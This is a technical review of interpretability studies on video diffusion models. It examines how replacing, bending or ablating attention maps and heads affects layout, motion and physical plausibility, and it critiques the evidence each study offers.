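The identity map returns 0, 1, 2, 3 unchanged, which is harmless here because these values are already consistent. During generation, however, each frame starts from its own noise, and the third frame might put the object at 2.6 instead of 2. A map that gives half the weight to the frame itself and a quarter to each neighbour would output 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.3, halving the error. The identity map leaves the value at 2.6. Because this layer then does nothing to correct differences between frames, the object's position, shape and colour can become inconsistent.

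Liu and colleagues also tried blends, $\alpha I + (1-\alpha)U$, and found that the clips change gradually between the two extremes. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25, so the object covers half the distance.

### Results in AnimateDiff

The main experiment used 93 prompts from VBench, a benchmark for video generators. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues generated two clips per attention layer, one with $I$ and one with $U$. All clips used the same seed, 25 denoising steps, and 16 frames of 512 × 512 pixels. To measure changes in frame layout, the team compared each clip with its unperturbed version using LPIPS and SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity. They also scored aesthetics and consistency between frames.

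In the **spatial layers**, the identity changed the layout most at the two ends of the U-Net, while uniform attention there did little. Neither replacement had much effect on consistency between frames, except in the 16th and last spatial layer, where the identity made it fall sharply. A spatial layer processes each frame separately, so it does not coordinate the frames itself. A likely explanation for the fall is that the identity disturbs the details of each frame differently, and few layers remain that could reconcile them.

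In the **temporal layers**, uniform attention maps tended to make clips static. Identity maps increased motion but made frames less consistent, most of all in the first and last layers. Identity maps also lowered aesthetic and imaging quality. Liu and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and conclude that space and time are entangled in the model.

Part of the drop in quality may come from the size of the activations, though. More than 70% of AnimateDiff's temporal maps have close to the maximum entropy, so the next layer normally receives something close to an average of the values across frames. If 16 values are uncorrelated and centred on zero, their average has about a sixteenth of the energy of a single value. Replacing a nearly uniform map with the identity can therefore send much larger activations into the next layer than it received in training.

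If uniform temporal maps produced still clips, a model whose temporal maps are mostly close to uniform should generate very little motion. Since the model does generate motion, it must come from the remaining maps or from small departures from uniformity. The average entropy per layer doesn't distinguish between these two sources.

The consistency scores can also mislead. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a common score for temporal consistency tends to favour static clips, so a perturbation that stops the motion can appear harmless or even beneficial.

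Independent work supports the link between concentrated temporal maps and motion. Bu, Ling and colleagues (2024) found in *ByTheWay* that the energy of temporal maps rises with the amount of motion in the clip, measured by optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames. They also split each row of the map into low and high frequencies. Clips were nearly static when they kept only the low frequencies, and had plenty of motion but constant flicker when they kept only the high ones. The lowest frequency of a row is its mean, $1/F$ for $F$ frames, so removing everything else would leave the uniform matrix. The high-frequency test is harder to interpret, because rows without their mean sum to 0 instead of 1, so the output is no longer a weighted average.

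Tang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal State Transport in Video Generation*, turned the two extremes into a diagnosis for Wan 2.2, a later version of Wan. They group tokens by frame to get an $F \times F$ map and compute

$$T(A) = \bar{\mathcal{H}}_{\text{row}}(A) - \bar{\mathcal{H}}_{\text{vN}}(A)$$

The first term is the average row entropy. The second is the entropy of the eigenvalues of $AA^\top$, after they are scaled to sum to 1, and it measures how many independent patterns the map can pass on. Both terms range from 0 to 1. The identity matrix has $T = -1$ because its rows are concentrated and it preserves every pattern, and the uniform matrix has $T = +1$ because it spreads each row evenly and preserves only the average. Tang and colleagues multiply the queries by $e^{\tau T}$, where $\tau$ is a small positive strength. This sharpens maps that mix too much and softens maps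 that mix too little. The mean of seven VBench scores rose from 88.26 to 88.64. This is slight evidence because the test used only three prompts per score and three seeds, but 50 human raters also preferred the corrected clips on all five qualities they judged.

### The conflict over the bottleneck

*Understanding Attention Mechanism in Video Diffusion Models* gives conflicting accounts of what happens when attention maps near the U-Net's bottleneck are replaced with the identity matrix. In discussing both spatial and temporal layers, it reports that this has no significant effect, while replacing the maps with uniform attention does. Later, it says that using the identity at the bottleneck changes the image's layout, and infers that the middle layers hold more structural information.

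The paper ties the first account to its bar charts of LPIPS and SSIM for each layer. The second account is an inference from its charts of entropy and energy, but it doesn't follow from them. The paper describes the maps at the two ends as closer to uniform than those at the bottleneck, so the identity should raise the energy most at the ends, not in the middle.

The four-token rows below show how much this matters. The first resembles a map at either end of the network, and the second resembles a map near the bottleneck.

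| First token's row | Distance to identity | Distance to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Swapping in the identity matrix changes the first row almost five times as much as the second. Given the entropy figures, this makes the first account the expected one, and it is probably correct. The conclusion that the middle maps carry structure may still hold, but the evidence for it would be the damage done by uniform attention. The supplement makes this less clear too, since it reports that both matrices affect structure at every layer, the identity more so.

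The table also points to a weakness in the whole design, which is that a layer can look important just because its map was far from the replacement. Moving every map the same distance toward $I$ would make the comparison fairer.

### CogVideoX and the meaning of entropy

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on CogVideoX-5B with 25-frame clips. Putting either matrix in the first layer drastically altered the layout, and the other shallow layers were also sensitive. Replacing maps in the deep layers had almost no effect. The team speculates that those layers add little to what the skip connections already carry, and leaves the question for later work.

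CogVideoX's maps have entropies of 15% to 45% of the maximum, so Liu and colleagues conclude that they are closer to the identity than AnimateDiff's. This comparison is shaky because the maximum depends on the size of the map. A token that attends equally to 16 tokens has 100% of the maximum entropy in a 16-token map, but only $\log 16 / \log 10{,}000$, or 30%, in a map of 10,000 tokens, which is roughly the size of CogVideoX's. Map size alone could account for much of the difference between the two models.

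A low-entropy attention map also isn't necessarily close to the identity. A map in which every token attends only to the one on its left has zero entropy, as the identity does. In a model with full attention across space and time, a concentrated map might keep a token's own content in place or follow an object from one frame to the next.

### Quality and editing methods

Liu and colleagues used their findings to build IE-Adapt (information entropy-driven adaptation), which needs no training. To improve a clip, it finds the layer with the highest entropy and adds a second guidance term to the usual one:

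$$\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing, A) + \omega\big[\epsilon(c, A) - \epsilon(\varnothing, A)\big] + \lambda\big[\epsilon(c, U) - \epsilon(c, I)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $c$ the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt, and the second argument is the map used in that layer. The extra term pushes the clip away from the output produced with the identity map and toward the output produced with uniform attention. On all 1,746 VBench prompts, the aesthetic score rose from 0.3238 to 0.3295 and subject consistency from 0.9819 to 0.9937, while motion smoothness fell from 0.9777 to 0.9740. None of the reported scores measures the amount of motion, so some of the gain in consistency may come from reduced motion.

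To edit a clip, IE-Adapt patches attention maps from the run that generated it into a run with a changed prompt, but only in the half of the layers with the lowest entropy, on the idea that these maps hold the layout. The edited clips matched the new prompt better than when the team patched every layer (a CLIP score, which compares pictures with text, of 29.38 against 27.94), but subject consistency was slightly lower (0.9913 against 0.9946). Patching only the lowest-entropy quarter raised the CLIP score further, to 29.74, and lowered consistency to 0.9864. One would expect these changes from patching fewer layers, whichever they are. Patching the highest-entropy half instead would help test whether low entropy matters, but the results table doesn't include that comparison.

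Jung and colleagues come closer to that comparison. To make CogVideoX copy the movement and layout of a reference clip, they inject value vectors recorded from that clip into some of the attention heads. Injecting vectors from low-entropy heads reproduced the reference motion better than injecting those from high-entropy heads. However, the entropy cut-off is not a clean boundary. On one set of clips, motion fidelity was 72.3 with the cut-off at the median entropy of 7, 69.1 at 9, and 67.1 at 6, so leaving out some low-entropy heads reduced fidelity more than including some high-entropy ones.

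### From network bending to AttentionBender

Artists developed a similar technique separately. In *Network Bending* (2021), Broad, Leymarie and Grierson inserted image filters between the layers of StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that produces a picture in a single pass. The filters rotate, scale, shift or threshold the network's internal feature maps. The name recalls circuit bending, in which musicians rewire toys and synthesizers to get unexpected sounds (Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, *Explainability-in-Action*, 2025). Broad and colleagues later extended the framework to a network that generates audio, and other artists applied bending to diffusion U-Nets.

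Changing a single feature in StyleGAN2 usually has little effect because the features are redundant, so Broad and colleagues grouped features whose activation maps had similar shapes. Zeroing one group removed the eyes from a face, and enlarging another group's active regions enlarged the nose. In a model of churches, zeroing a group in the third layer removed only a small piece of roof, but multiplying the same group by 5 removed the trees in front of the building and added gables to it. They argue from this that ablation alone can't reveal what a feature does. Zeroing can indeed miss effects, but a fivefold increase may push the network well outside its normal range, so we can't conclude from the vanished trees that this group controls trees in ordinary pictures.

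In *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson (2026) extended the practice to the small Wan 2.1 model. Their tool takes the cross-attention map for each word, arranges it as a stack of frames, and rotates, scales, shifts, flips, blurs, sharpens or amplifies every frame. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and returns the map to the network. Cole and Grierson generated 4,560 short clips from five prompts and three seeds, using 10 denoising steps per clip, and arranged them in a large grid beneath the unperturbed clips for comparison.

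Shifting the maps of all words moved the main subject in the same direction, but the subject often smeared or broke apart as it moved. Enlarging the maps by 4% made a ship slightly larger, and greater enlargements distorted it. Rotating the maps mostly caused deformation. Blurring the maps smoothed fur, foliage and faces without blurring the picture, and sharpening them added texture, often in the background as well.

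The vertical flip is the most informative case. The horse's head stayed above its feet and the sky above the ground, though parts of the animal became badly deformed. Cole and Grierson take this to mean that cross-attention distributes content over the frame, while the value vectors and feed-forward layers probably determine what the content looks like. At least part of the result can be explained more simply. The map for "horse" marks where the horse goes but doesn't separately mark its head and feet, so flipping it moves that region without specifying which way up the horse should be.

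Bending one word's attention map usually changed little. Cole and Grierson attribute this to redundancy, since the text encoder may already have spread the word's meaning over its neighbours. Changes had more effect in the first three steps than in the last three, and more in blocks 13 to 18 (counting from 0) than in the earliest or latest blocks. Restricting the change to six of the 30 blocks weakened its effect, as expected from a smaller perturbation.

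Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson (2026), in *Real-Time AttentionBender*, extended the tool to self-attention and the feed-forward network, down to single hidden neurons. It runs at about 15 frames a second on versions of Wan built for live generation, so an artist can move a slider and watch the clip change. Here, changing the attention to a few words did have a clear effect. Varying the attention to "purple tulip" between zero and its normal strength changed the flower's colour but not the composition. Noise in the hidden neurons of early blocks tended to disturb coarse shapes, while noise in late blocks tended to disturb fine detail. These live models also store keys and values from earlier frames, which can weaken the effect of a change made partway through. If moving a slider has no visible effect, the cause may therefore be the stored keys and values rather than an unimportant component,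 unless the artist has reset them.

Both tools are good at revealing effects that nobody thought to measure, but the artists' observations are weaker evidence than a controlled measurement. Cole and Grierson judged the clips by eye, knowing which operation had produced each one, and they illustrate their patterns with selected examples rather than counts. Each setting appears in at most 15 combinations of prompt and seed, and no control tests the effect of an equally large but meaningless scrambling of the attention map. They present their findings as a description of one model's behaviour, not as general laws, and Cole and colleagues plan quantitative studies and trials with other artists.

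The claim about shifted maps would be easy to test on clips like these. A detector could locate the subject in each clip and its matched baseline, and a regression could relate how far the subject moved to how far the map moved. A slope of 1 would mean that the subject moves as far as the map, and a slope of 0 that its movement doesn't depend on the map's. Clips in which the detector finds no subject would count as failures, and their share would measure how often the subject falls apart.

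## Switching off individual attention heads

Overwriting a layer's attention map affects all of its heads at once. Li and colleagues instead studied individual heads to find out which of the small Wan model's 360 cross-attention heads determine where an object moves. Their main example is a basketball that falls onto a wooden floor and bounces several times. Wan generates a plausible clip with one seed, but with three others the ball bounces in mid-air, floats or suddenly freezes.

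### Several positions narrow to one

A latent decoded after a few steps looks mostly like noise, so the team followed the cross-attention map for the word "basketball" instead. Averaged over the twelve heads in block 27, the map has no clear pattern at step 1. By step 3 it has several bright spots, which Li and colleagues call candidate regions because a frame may contain more than one possible position for the ball. The spots converge by about step 5 of 50, and by step 7 the map shows a clear path. On Wan's default schedule, noise still has a weight of about 0.98 at step 5, so the model seems to fix the ball's path long before a viewer could see the ball.

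To measure this, the team computed how much of a head's attention falls where the ball ends up:

$$Q = \sum_{z,y,x} P(z,y,x)\,M(z,y,x)$$

Here $P$ is the head's map for "basketball", rescaled to sum to 1 over the whole clip, and $M$ is 1 inside the ball's final region and 0 elsewhere. An algorithm finds the final region by drawing a circle around the brightest area in each frame of the map at the last step. If the ball fills 2% of the clip, a head that attends evenly to everything scores 0.02, and a head that attends only to the ball scores 1.

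In block 15, the scores of most heads jump at around step 5, and the entropy of their maps changes sharply at the same time. Entropy alone would be misleading, though. Head 1's map is concentrated throughout, but its $Q$ stays at zero because it attends to places where the ball never goes.

### Heads that trace the path and heads that control it

Li and colleagues gave every cross-attention head two scores. The first, which they call convergence speed, is the average of $Q$ over the first ten steps. It measures the level of $Q$ more than its speed, since a head that stays at 0.3 throughout scores the same as one that jumps from 0 to 0.6 after step 5. The second score is the head's contribution, which is roughly how much the velocity in the ball's final region would change if the head's output were the same everywhere. They estimated this by attribution patching.

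The two scores at step 2 divide the heads into four types. The team set all heads of one type to zero at every denoising step and watched the resulting clip.

| Type of head | Convergence speed | Contribution | Clip after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither traces the path nor contributes much | Below 0.1 | Below 0.5 | The ball doesn't move at all |
| The same, but sparing blocks 0 and 1 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.5 | Same shape and path |
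| Contributes without tracing the path | Below 0.1 | Above 0.5 | Same shape and path |
| Traces the path and contributes | Above 0.1 | Above 1.0 | The path collapses |
| Traces the path but contributes little | Above 0.1 | Very low | Slightly different start, same path |

The main finding is in the last two rows. Both types of head have attention maps that show the ball's trajectory, but switching them off changes the trajectory for only one type. Li and colleagues explain the difference through the residual stream. The contributing heads add basketball content to the tokens along the path. Other heads compute their queries from those same tokens, so their maps also highlight the path, whether or not their own outputs matter. An attention map can therefore show a clear trajectory that was determined elsewhere in the network.

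The heads that trace the path and contribute are also fewer than those in the first two types, so the damage doesn't come simply from removing more heads. But the result doesn't show what these heads do. By definition, they deliver much of the prompt's content to the place where the ball ends up. Without them, the model may lack the information to draw a coherent ball anywhere, which would wreck the path even if the heads had no part in choosing it. Li and colleagues define motion planning broadly enough to cover both supplying the content and placing it, and they credit self-attention with choosing the position.

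The top row of the table is harder to reconcile with a small set of controlling heads. Ablating the heads with the lowest scores on both measures stopped the ball completely. Li and colleagues suggest that this group includes many heads from blocks 0 and 1, which they describe as acting at the very beginning of denoising and initialising the motion. But these blocks come first in the network and run at all 50 steps, so ablating their heads changes the input to every later block throughout denoising. The ball may therefore stop for reasons that have little to do with motion. Either way, heads that look unimportant individually were necessary as a group. The team decided to spare these heads only after seeing the first result. Zeroing them alone, and only during the first five steps, would test whether they initialise the motion.

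These findings rest on a handful of clips, and the unperturbed clip for the second basketball seed already breaks the laws of physics. The team reports that the classification holds in the great majority of scenarios, but gives no counts and shows only the two basketball seeds and the sliding block. They also judged the clips by eye and did not ablate random sets of heads for comparison. Tracking the ball in each frame would make it possible to measure how far its path departs from the baseline, instead of just describing the path as collapsing, and to count separately how often the ball disappears.

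### How a wrong position spreads

If cross-attention makes the basketball appear, another part of the model must keep its positions consistent across frames. In Wan, only self-attention passes information between video tokens, so Li and colleagues looked there for the cause of the physical errors.

Li and colleagues picked a region in the first frame and mapped where it attends in the others. Most of the attention went to the same location in every frame, even though the ball had moved. They attribute this to RoPE, the position encoding, which, other things equal, favours nearby tokens. This preference helps keep an object in one piece within a frame, but between frames it favours an object that stays where it is. They call this the spatial anchoring effect.

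To follow the competition between candidates, they measured how strongly two regions in different frames attend to each other:

$$\mathrm{MC}(a,b) = \bar{C}(a \to b)\;\bar{C}(b \to a)$$

Here $\bar{C}(a \to b)$ is the share of region $a$'s attention to the other frame that goes to region $b$, averaged over the heads. If 60% of $a$'s attention to the other frame goes to $b$, and 50% of $b$'s goes to $a$, their mutual consistency is 0.30. A candidate's overall score is the average of its best match in each frame.

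One failed clip, in which the ball bounces in the air and then stops, illustrates the proposed mechanism. In latent frame 14, a candidate position low in the picture had the top score at step 2, but by step 3 a candidate higher up scored 0.33 against its 0.21. Latent frame 10, one second earlier in the clip, had already settled on a position with a score of 0.63. The higher candidate in frame 14 was close to that position, so the two regions attended to each other and its score rose. The lower candidate was physically more plausible but too far away to benefit. On this account, a frame that settles early on a bad position pulls neighbouring frames toward it, which leaves the ball hanging in the air.

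The scores fit this explanation, but similar reversals happen in the plausible clip too. In frame 4 of that clip, one candidate led by 0.44 to 0.37 at step 3 and was behind by 0.34 to 0.62 one step later. Across the network, the candidates that eventually win often score below their closest rivals in the first few steps. Reversals are therefore a normal part of early denoising, and we still need to explain why the wrong candidate sometimes wins. Li and colleagues say their other failed clips share the mechanism, but they trace it in detail only in this one.

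This part of the work is also observational. The team labels the candidate closest to the ball's final position the winner, so its score is likely to rise as the latent approaches the finished clip, whatever caused the ball to end up there. A direct test would be to block attention between frame 10 and the high candidate in frame 14 at step 3 and check whether the ball continues to fall.

### Rescaling the position encoding

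Li and colleagues instead tested the account by weakening the preference for nearby positions throughout the network. They multiply the rotation angles for rows and columns by a factor $\lambda$ below 1, which changes each pair's contribution to the dot product to

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[q\,k^{*}\,e^{i\lambda(m-n)\theta}\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, two tokens ten rows apart interact as if they were seven rows apart. The effect is largest for the fastest-rotating pairs. For a pair with $\theta = 1$ and identical query and key, tokens two rows apart contribute $\cos 2 = -0.42$ without the change and $\cos 1.4 = 0.17$ with it. The change does not affect the time axis and applies only during the first five steps, when the candidates compete.

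On the basketball prompt, the change improved the ball's path, but only after the team tuned $\lambda$ by hand for each clip, between 0.50 and 0.90. Even then, paths were often unstable and objects did not always persist. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because choosing the best of several versions of each clip would improve the results even if changing $\lambda$ only produced random variation.

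The test on VideoPhy, a benchmark of everyday physical interactions, avoids this problem. The team generated one clip for each of 343 prompts, all with the same seed and with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.70. Human raters judged whether each clip followed the prompt and whether it obeyed physical common sense, without knowing which version had produced it. The team used human raters because the benchmark's automatic judges often described things that weren't in the clips.

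| Version of the small Wan model | Extra training | Rewritten prompts | Physically plausible clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | No | No | 29.45% |
| Rescaled RoPE | No | No | 39.94% |
| Ordinary model | No | Yes | 44.31% |
| Rescaled RoPE | No | Yes | 58.89% |
| LoRA | Yes | No | 35.57% |
| VideoREPA | Yes | No | 37.90% |
| LoRA and rescaled RoPE | Yes | No | 41.98% |
| LoRA and rescaled RoPE | Yes | Yes | 62.68% |

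LoRA fine-tunes a network with relatively little computation by training small matrices added to its weights. The training data here were about 48,000 clips of physical phenomena. VideoREPA also uses a separate video-understanding network to guide the fine-tuning.

Rescaling, which required no training, raised the number of clips that raters judged physically plausible from 101 to 137. If the two sets of clips are treated as independent samples, the difference is about 2.9 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The share of clips that followed the prompt also rose, from 53.64% to 57.43%, so the clips didn't become more plausible by ignoring the prompt.

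Li and colleagues prefer the trained version because it doesn't need manual tuning and, they say, generally performs better. On VideoPhy, though, a fixed $\lambda$ worked almost as well without training. The fine-tuned model with rescaled RoPE produced 144 plausible clips, seven more than the untrained one, a difference well within the range of chance. Rewriting the prompts with fuller descriptions of the objects and their motion helped more than rescaling did, and the two gains were largely additive.

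The improvement extends beyond moving solid objects, the case the account describes. Rescaling without training added 8.1 percentage points for interactions between solids, 16.9 for solids with fluids and 7.2 for fluids with fluids. Li and colleagues expect the largest benefit where objects move a long way, but the similar gains for solids alone and fluids alone suggest that rescaling also helps in other ways.

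Shrinking distances makes every token draw from a wider area, which could change the layout, the size of objects or the amount of movement. The benchmark scores don't include a measure of movement, and the team doesn't report whether, in the clips that improved, candidates compete for longer or early frames influence later ones less. The account also predicts that raising $\lambda$ above 1 will make the failures more common, and that applying $\lambda = 0.7$ only after the path has settled will do little. Both predictions would be simple to test.

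Li and colleagues also trained a separate $\lambda$ for each self-attention head and noise level. The values fell below 1 for about half of the heads and rose above 1 for the other half, the average stayed near 1, and the clips became no more plausible. They argue that motion makes up only a small part of what the training error measures, so reducing that error does little to improve it. That may be right, but one would also expect this result if the original decay suits what most heads normally do. In that case, a uniform reduction may help only because it acts briefly, during the few steps in which positions are not yet settled.

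### A preregistered test with random heads

The missing random control is the strength of an experiment by Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*. They used an Open-Sora design that keeps temporal attention separate, as AnimateDiff does, and trained nine versions from scratch on clips of human actions. With 16 frames per clip, every temporal head has a 16 × 16 map, which the team recorded throughout training and scored by

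$$\mathrm{CFAC} = 1 - \frac{\bar{\mathcal{H}}}{\log 16}$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is the average entropy of the map's rows. A head that attends evenly to all frames scores 0, and a head that attends to a single frame scores 1.

A small minority of heads became much more concentrated during training, while the rest stayed diffuse or grew more so. In one run of the 760-million-parameter model, the average concentration over all 448 heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110, while the average for the 16 heads that Ha and colleagues selected rose from 0.258 to 0.488. Nearly all the selected heads whose maps the team examined ended up attending mainly to the same frame or an adjacent one. In one head, the weight on the same frame grew from 0.062, about what uniform attention would give, to 0.764.

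Such heads may help keep a clip consistent over time. Ha and colleagues tested this by ablation, registering the selected heads and their prediction before generating the clips. They zeroed ten selected heads from that run and, separately, ten heads drawn at random from those that had not specialised. For each of 32 prompts, they generated three clips from identical noise, one unperturbed and one for each ablation.

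The registered measure was warp error, which is computed by shifting one frame along the estimated motion and comparing the result with the next frame. The team predicted that removing the selected heads would raise warp error relative to both the baseline and random ablation.

| Clips | Warp error | Motion (pixels per frame) | Perceptual change between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 0.0285 | 3.549 | 0.140 |
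| Ten selected heads zeroed | 0.0257 | 2.654 | 0.119 |
| Ten random heads zeroed | 0.0254 | 3.227 | 0.127 |

Warp error fell instead, and neither registered comparison supported the prediction (p = 0.983 and p = 0.939). The motion figures suggest that it fell because the clips moved less, rather than because removing heads made them more consistent. Within each group of clips, warp error rises with the amount of motion, with rank correlations of about 0.91. A nearly still clip is easy to predict from one frame to the next, so an ablation that reduces motion lowers warp error even if it makes the remaining motion less coherent.

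Removing the selected heads cut motion by 25%, compared with 9% for the random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). The team also decided to examine motion only after seeing the registered result. A comparison based on perceptual change between frames, also added afterwards, found no clear difference between selected and random heads (p = 0.378). Ha and colleagues therefore don't claim that the selected heads control motion or consistency. They can't rule it out either, because they tested only 32 clips and used a confounded measure.

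The average warp error divided by the average motion gives a rough measure of inconsistency per pixel of movement. It is 0.0080 in the unperturbed clips, 0.0079 after random ablation and 0.0097 after ablation of the selected heads, so by this measure the clips without the selected heads were about a fifth less consistent. A comparison of clips with equal motion could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from the raw score. The higher ratio is not evidence that the selected heads play a role, though, because if even a still clip has some warp error, the ratio rises automatically as motion shrinks.

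The random control is also weak because its heads are not matched to the selected heads by depth. Three of the ten selected heads are in the first two blocks and none comes after block 14 (counting from 0), whereas no random heads are in the first two blocks and four come after block 14. If early heads generally matter more, as the basketball ablations suggest for cross-attention in Wan, switching off the selected heads could reduce motion more because of their position rather than their specialisation. Drawing the random heads from the same blocks as the selected heads, and repeating the draw many times, would separate the two explanations.

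Even so, zeroing ten unremarkable heads as a control was enough to reduce motion in the Open-Sora model. Loss of motion can therefore be a general effect of damaging attention, so a basketball that stops moving after an ablation doesn't show that the ablated heads planned its path.

Every training run had selected heads in the first temporal block, but which heads were selected within that block varied between runs about as much as chance would predict. Head 15 of that block attended mainly to the next frame in one run and to the previous frame in another. The list of important heads in Wan therefore applies to one set of trained weights, and a model retrained from a different seed might use other heads.

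### Heads that match points across frames

Other researchers choose layers or heads by how well they match the same point of an object in different frames. These studies often observe one thing carefully but intervene on another, so it is easy to overestimate the causal evidence.

Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, introduced DiffTrack, a method for finding such matches. They compare the query of a token in the first frame with every key in a later frame, and treat the highest-scoring position as the point's new location. They then check the result against a conventional point tracker. On 100 clips from the small CogVideoX model, matching by queries and keys was more accurate than matching by the attention layers' output features. They also gave each combination of layer and denoising step a score that combines accuracy,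 confidence and the total weight of attention between frames. The 20 best combinations all came from a single layer.

Some layers gave confident but wrong matches because they matched each point to its original location in every frame. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the position embeddings. Li and colleagues found that attention between frames in Wan can favour position over content, and this result is independent evidence of the same bias in another model. In CogVideoX, though, the bias was strong in particular layers, while others tracked the moving points well. The results don't show what happens to matching when the motion goes wrong, because the team kept only clips with consistent motion, selecting the best 50 of about 300 prompts in each of two categories.

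Matching improved through most of denoising and declined slightly at the end, whereas the path settles by step 5. The step at which motion is easiest to read can differ from the step at which it is set, because a noisy latent makes it hard to match fine points even if the rough path is already fixed. Nam and colleagues also found that early steps rely more on the text and on attention within each frame to set the layout, while attention between frames dominates later.

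DiffTrack's practical test is an intervention. At each step, the team runs the network a second time with the attention between frames set to zero in three layers that match points well. They then push the prediction away from that damaged version:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon + s\,(\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon})$$

where $\epsilon$ is the normal noise prediction, $\hat{\epsilon}$ the damaged one and $s$ the strength of the push. In the small CogVideoX model, human raters preferred the motion of the guided clips in 85% of comparisons, and in the larger model in 59%. A benchmark score for the amount of motion rose as well, from 0.79 to 0.82 in the small model, so the gain in consistency didn't come from freezing the clips. This shows that the damaged prediction contains a useful contrast. Showing that these layers establish the correspondences would take the same treatment of other layers, with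 an equal change in the prediction.

Jung and colleagues moved from layers to single heads in their method for copying motion from a reference clip. They classified a CogVideoX head as a motion head if its attention map resembled a template that links the same positions across frames. To check this classification, they compared the displacements implied by each head's matches with optical flow. The displacements from motion heads were closer to the optical flow than those from spatial heads. The team later found the same difference in Wan.

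To transfer the motion, an optimiser adjusts the noisy latent until the displacements read from the chosen heads match those of the reference clip. Motion fidelity was 66.2 with the motion heads, 63.1 with all heads and 53.6 with only the spatial heads. This shows that the motion heads give a cleaner reading of motion, and that a latent which produces the desired reading tends to produce the desired movement. Because the heads are used only to measure motion, the comparison doesn't show what the model would do without them.

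A shorter experiment perturbed the motion heads using the same method as DiffTrack's guidance. On 100 clips, this raised image quality by 14%, aesthetics by 8% and the amount of motion by 15% compared with ordinary CogVideoX. These figures don't include a comparison with perturbing other heads, which might produce similar gains.

Corsetti, Giuliari and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free steering of video diffusion models for functional object interaction*, used motion heads to predict a clip before the model had finished it. Their aim was to generate videos that a robot could imitate, such as the opening of the top left drawer of a dresser. Video models often open the wrong drawer or several at once. The team worked with HunyuanVideo 1.5 and scored each head on the target object by

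$$S = \mu\, r\, \nu$$

where $\mu$ is the fraction of matches that move a significant distance, $r$ is how well their directions agree, and $\nu$ is the proportion that land on different tokens. A head with values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 scores 0.50. If the same head sent nearly all its matches to a few tokens, so that $\nu$ was 0.05, it would score only 0.04. Corsetti and colleagues also rejected heads that pointed in the same direction in every scene, which a high score on one clip can't reveal. They kept the ten best heads, calibrated on 46 scenes in which the model had moved the correct object.

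After 15% of the denoising steps, the ten heads predicted the direction of movement well, but predicted poorly whether the object would move. On 178 test tasks set in 63 indoor scenes, the median error in direction was 9.6 degrees when the matches passed the team's checks for coherent motion, though some large errors raised the mean to 35.1 degrees. When the matches failed the checks, the median error was 44.7 degrees. As a test of whether the object would move, the checks had 61% precision and 79% recall. The object moved in 52% of the clips, so out of 100 clips, the checks would pass about 41 of the 52 with movement, but also about 25 of the 48 without it.

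The intervention again acts on the latent. During the first 80% of denoising, the method replaces everything outside a region around the target with a noised copy of the starting image. The region grows in the direction the heads predict, so the drawer has room to open while the rest of the scene stays fixed. The ordinary model scored 13.4 out of 100 for the accuracy of the object's movement. Growing the region equally in all directions raised the score to 21.0, and growing it in the direction read from the ten heads raised it to 25.4. Reading the direction from every head in the same layers gave 21.0, and reading it from all heads in the model gave 21.4.

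How well the motion can be read therefore depends heavily on which heads are used, and averaging over a whole layer loses the advantage of choosing them. This doesn't show that the ten heads also produce the motion, because the basketball heads that traced the path without contributing to it might have predicted its direction just as well. A first test would be to zero the ten heads from the first step and compare the drawer's movement with its movement when ten other heads from the same layers are zeroed instead.

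## Adding noise to whole blocks to locate physical plausibility

Motion may be easy to read from a head that has no part in producing it, and the same could be true of whole blocks. Esmati and colleagues trained probes on the blocks of three video generators to tell possible events from impossible ones. They then added noise to one block at a time to see where it made a clip look less plausible. The blocks where the probes worked best were not the ones where noise reduced plausibility most.

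### Running the sampler backward

Training a probe for plausibility requires videos labelled as possible or impossible, which the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks supply in matched pairs. In an impossible IntPhys clip, an object might vanish behind a screen or change shape while out of sight. InfLevel adds violations of gravity and solidity. Because the generators didn't make these videos, the videos have no corresponding starting noise or activations.

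Esmati and colleagues recover both by encoding a video into a latent and running the solver in reverse, from $t=1$ to $t=0$. Undoing an Euler step exactly would require the velocity at the earlier latent, which is the unknown. They use the velocity at the later one:

$$x_t \approx x_{t+h} - h\,u(x_{t+h},\, t+h)$$

This takes one pass of the network per step but leaves a small error. For example, if the velocity always equalled the latent, a step forward with $h = 0.05$ would multiply the latent by 1.05 and a step back would multiply it by 0.95, leaving 0.9975 of the original. After 20 steps in each direction, the latent would have lost about 5% of its size. With 100 steps of 0.01, it would lose about 1%. The paper proves that, in general, the bound on the error is proportional to $h$.

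The main experiments use 100 steps and a guidance scale of 1, which leaves only the prompted run in the guidance formula. At each block, the team averages the activations over all tokens, fits a linear classifier on 60% of the scenes, and tests it on the other 40%.

### What the probes could read

Halfway along the path, where noise and clip have equal weight, the probes on the small Wan model reached 81.27% accuracy, averaged over blocks and both benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, another open generator, also beat all four video encoders in the comparison. One of these encoders, V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, scored 71.36%, although V-JEPA models learn by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, which might seem better preparation for judging physics than removing noise.

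At every noise level except zero, the best block in each generator scored above 76% accuracy, and Wan's best reached 88.90%. Accuracy was usually lowest in the first two blocks and highest in intermediate-to-late blocks, roughly where *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* found that physical variables become readable in video encoders. The same activations also revealed the starting position and speed of a thrown ball.

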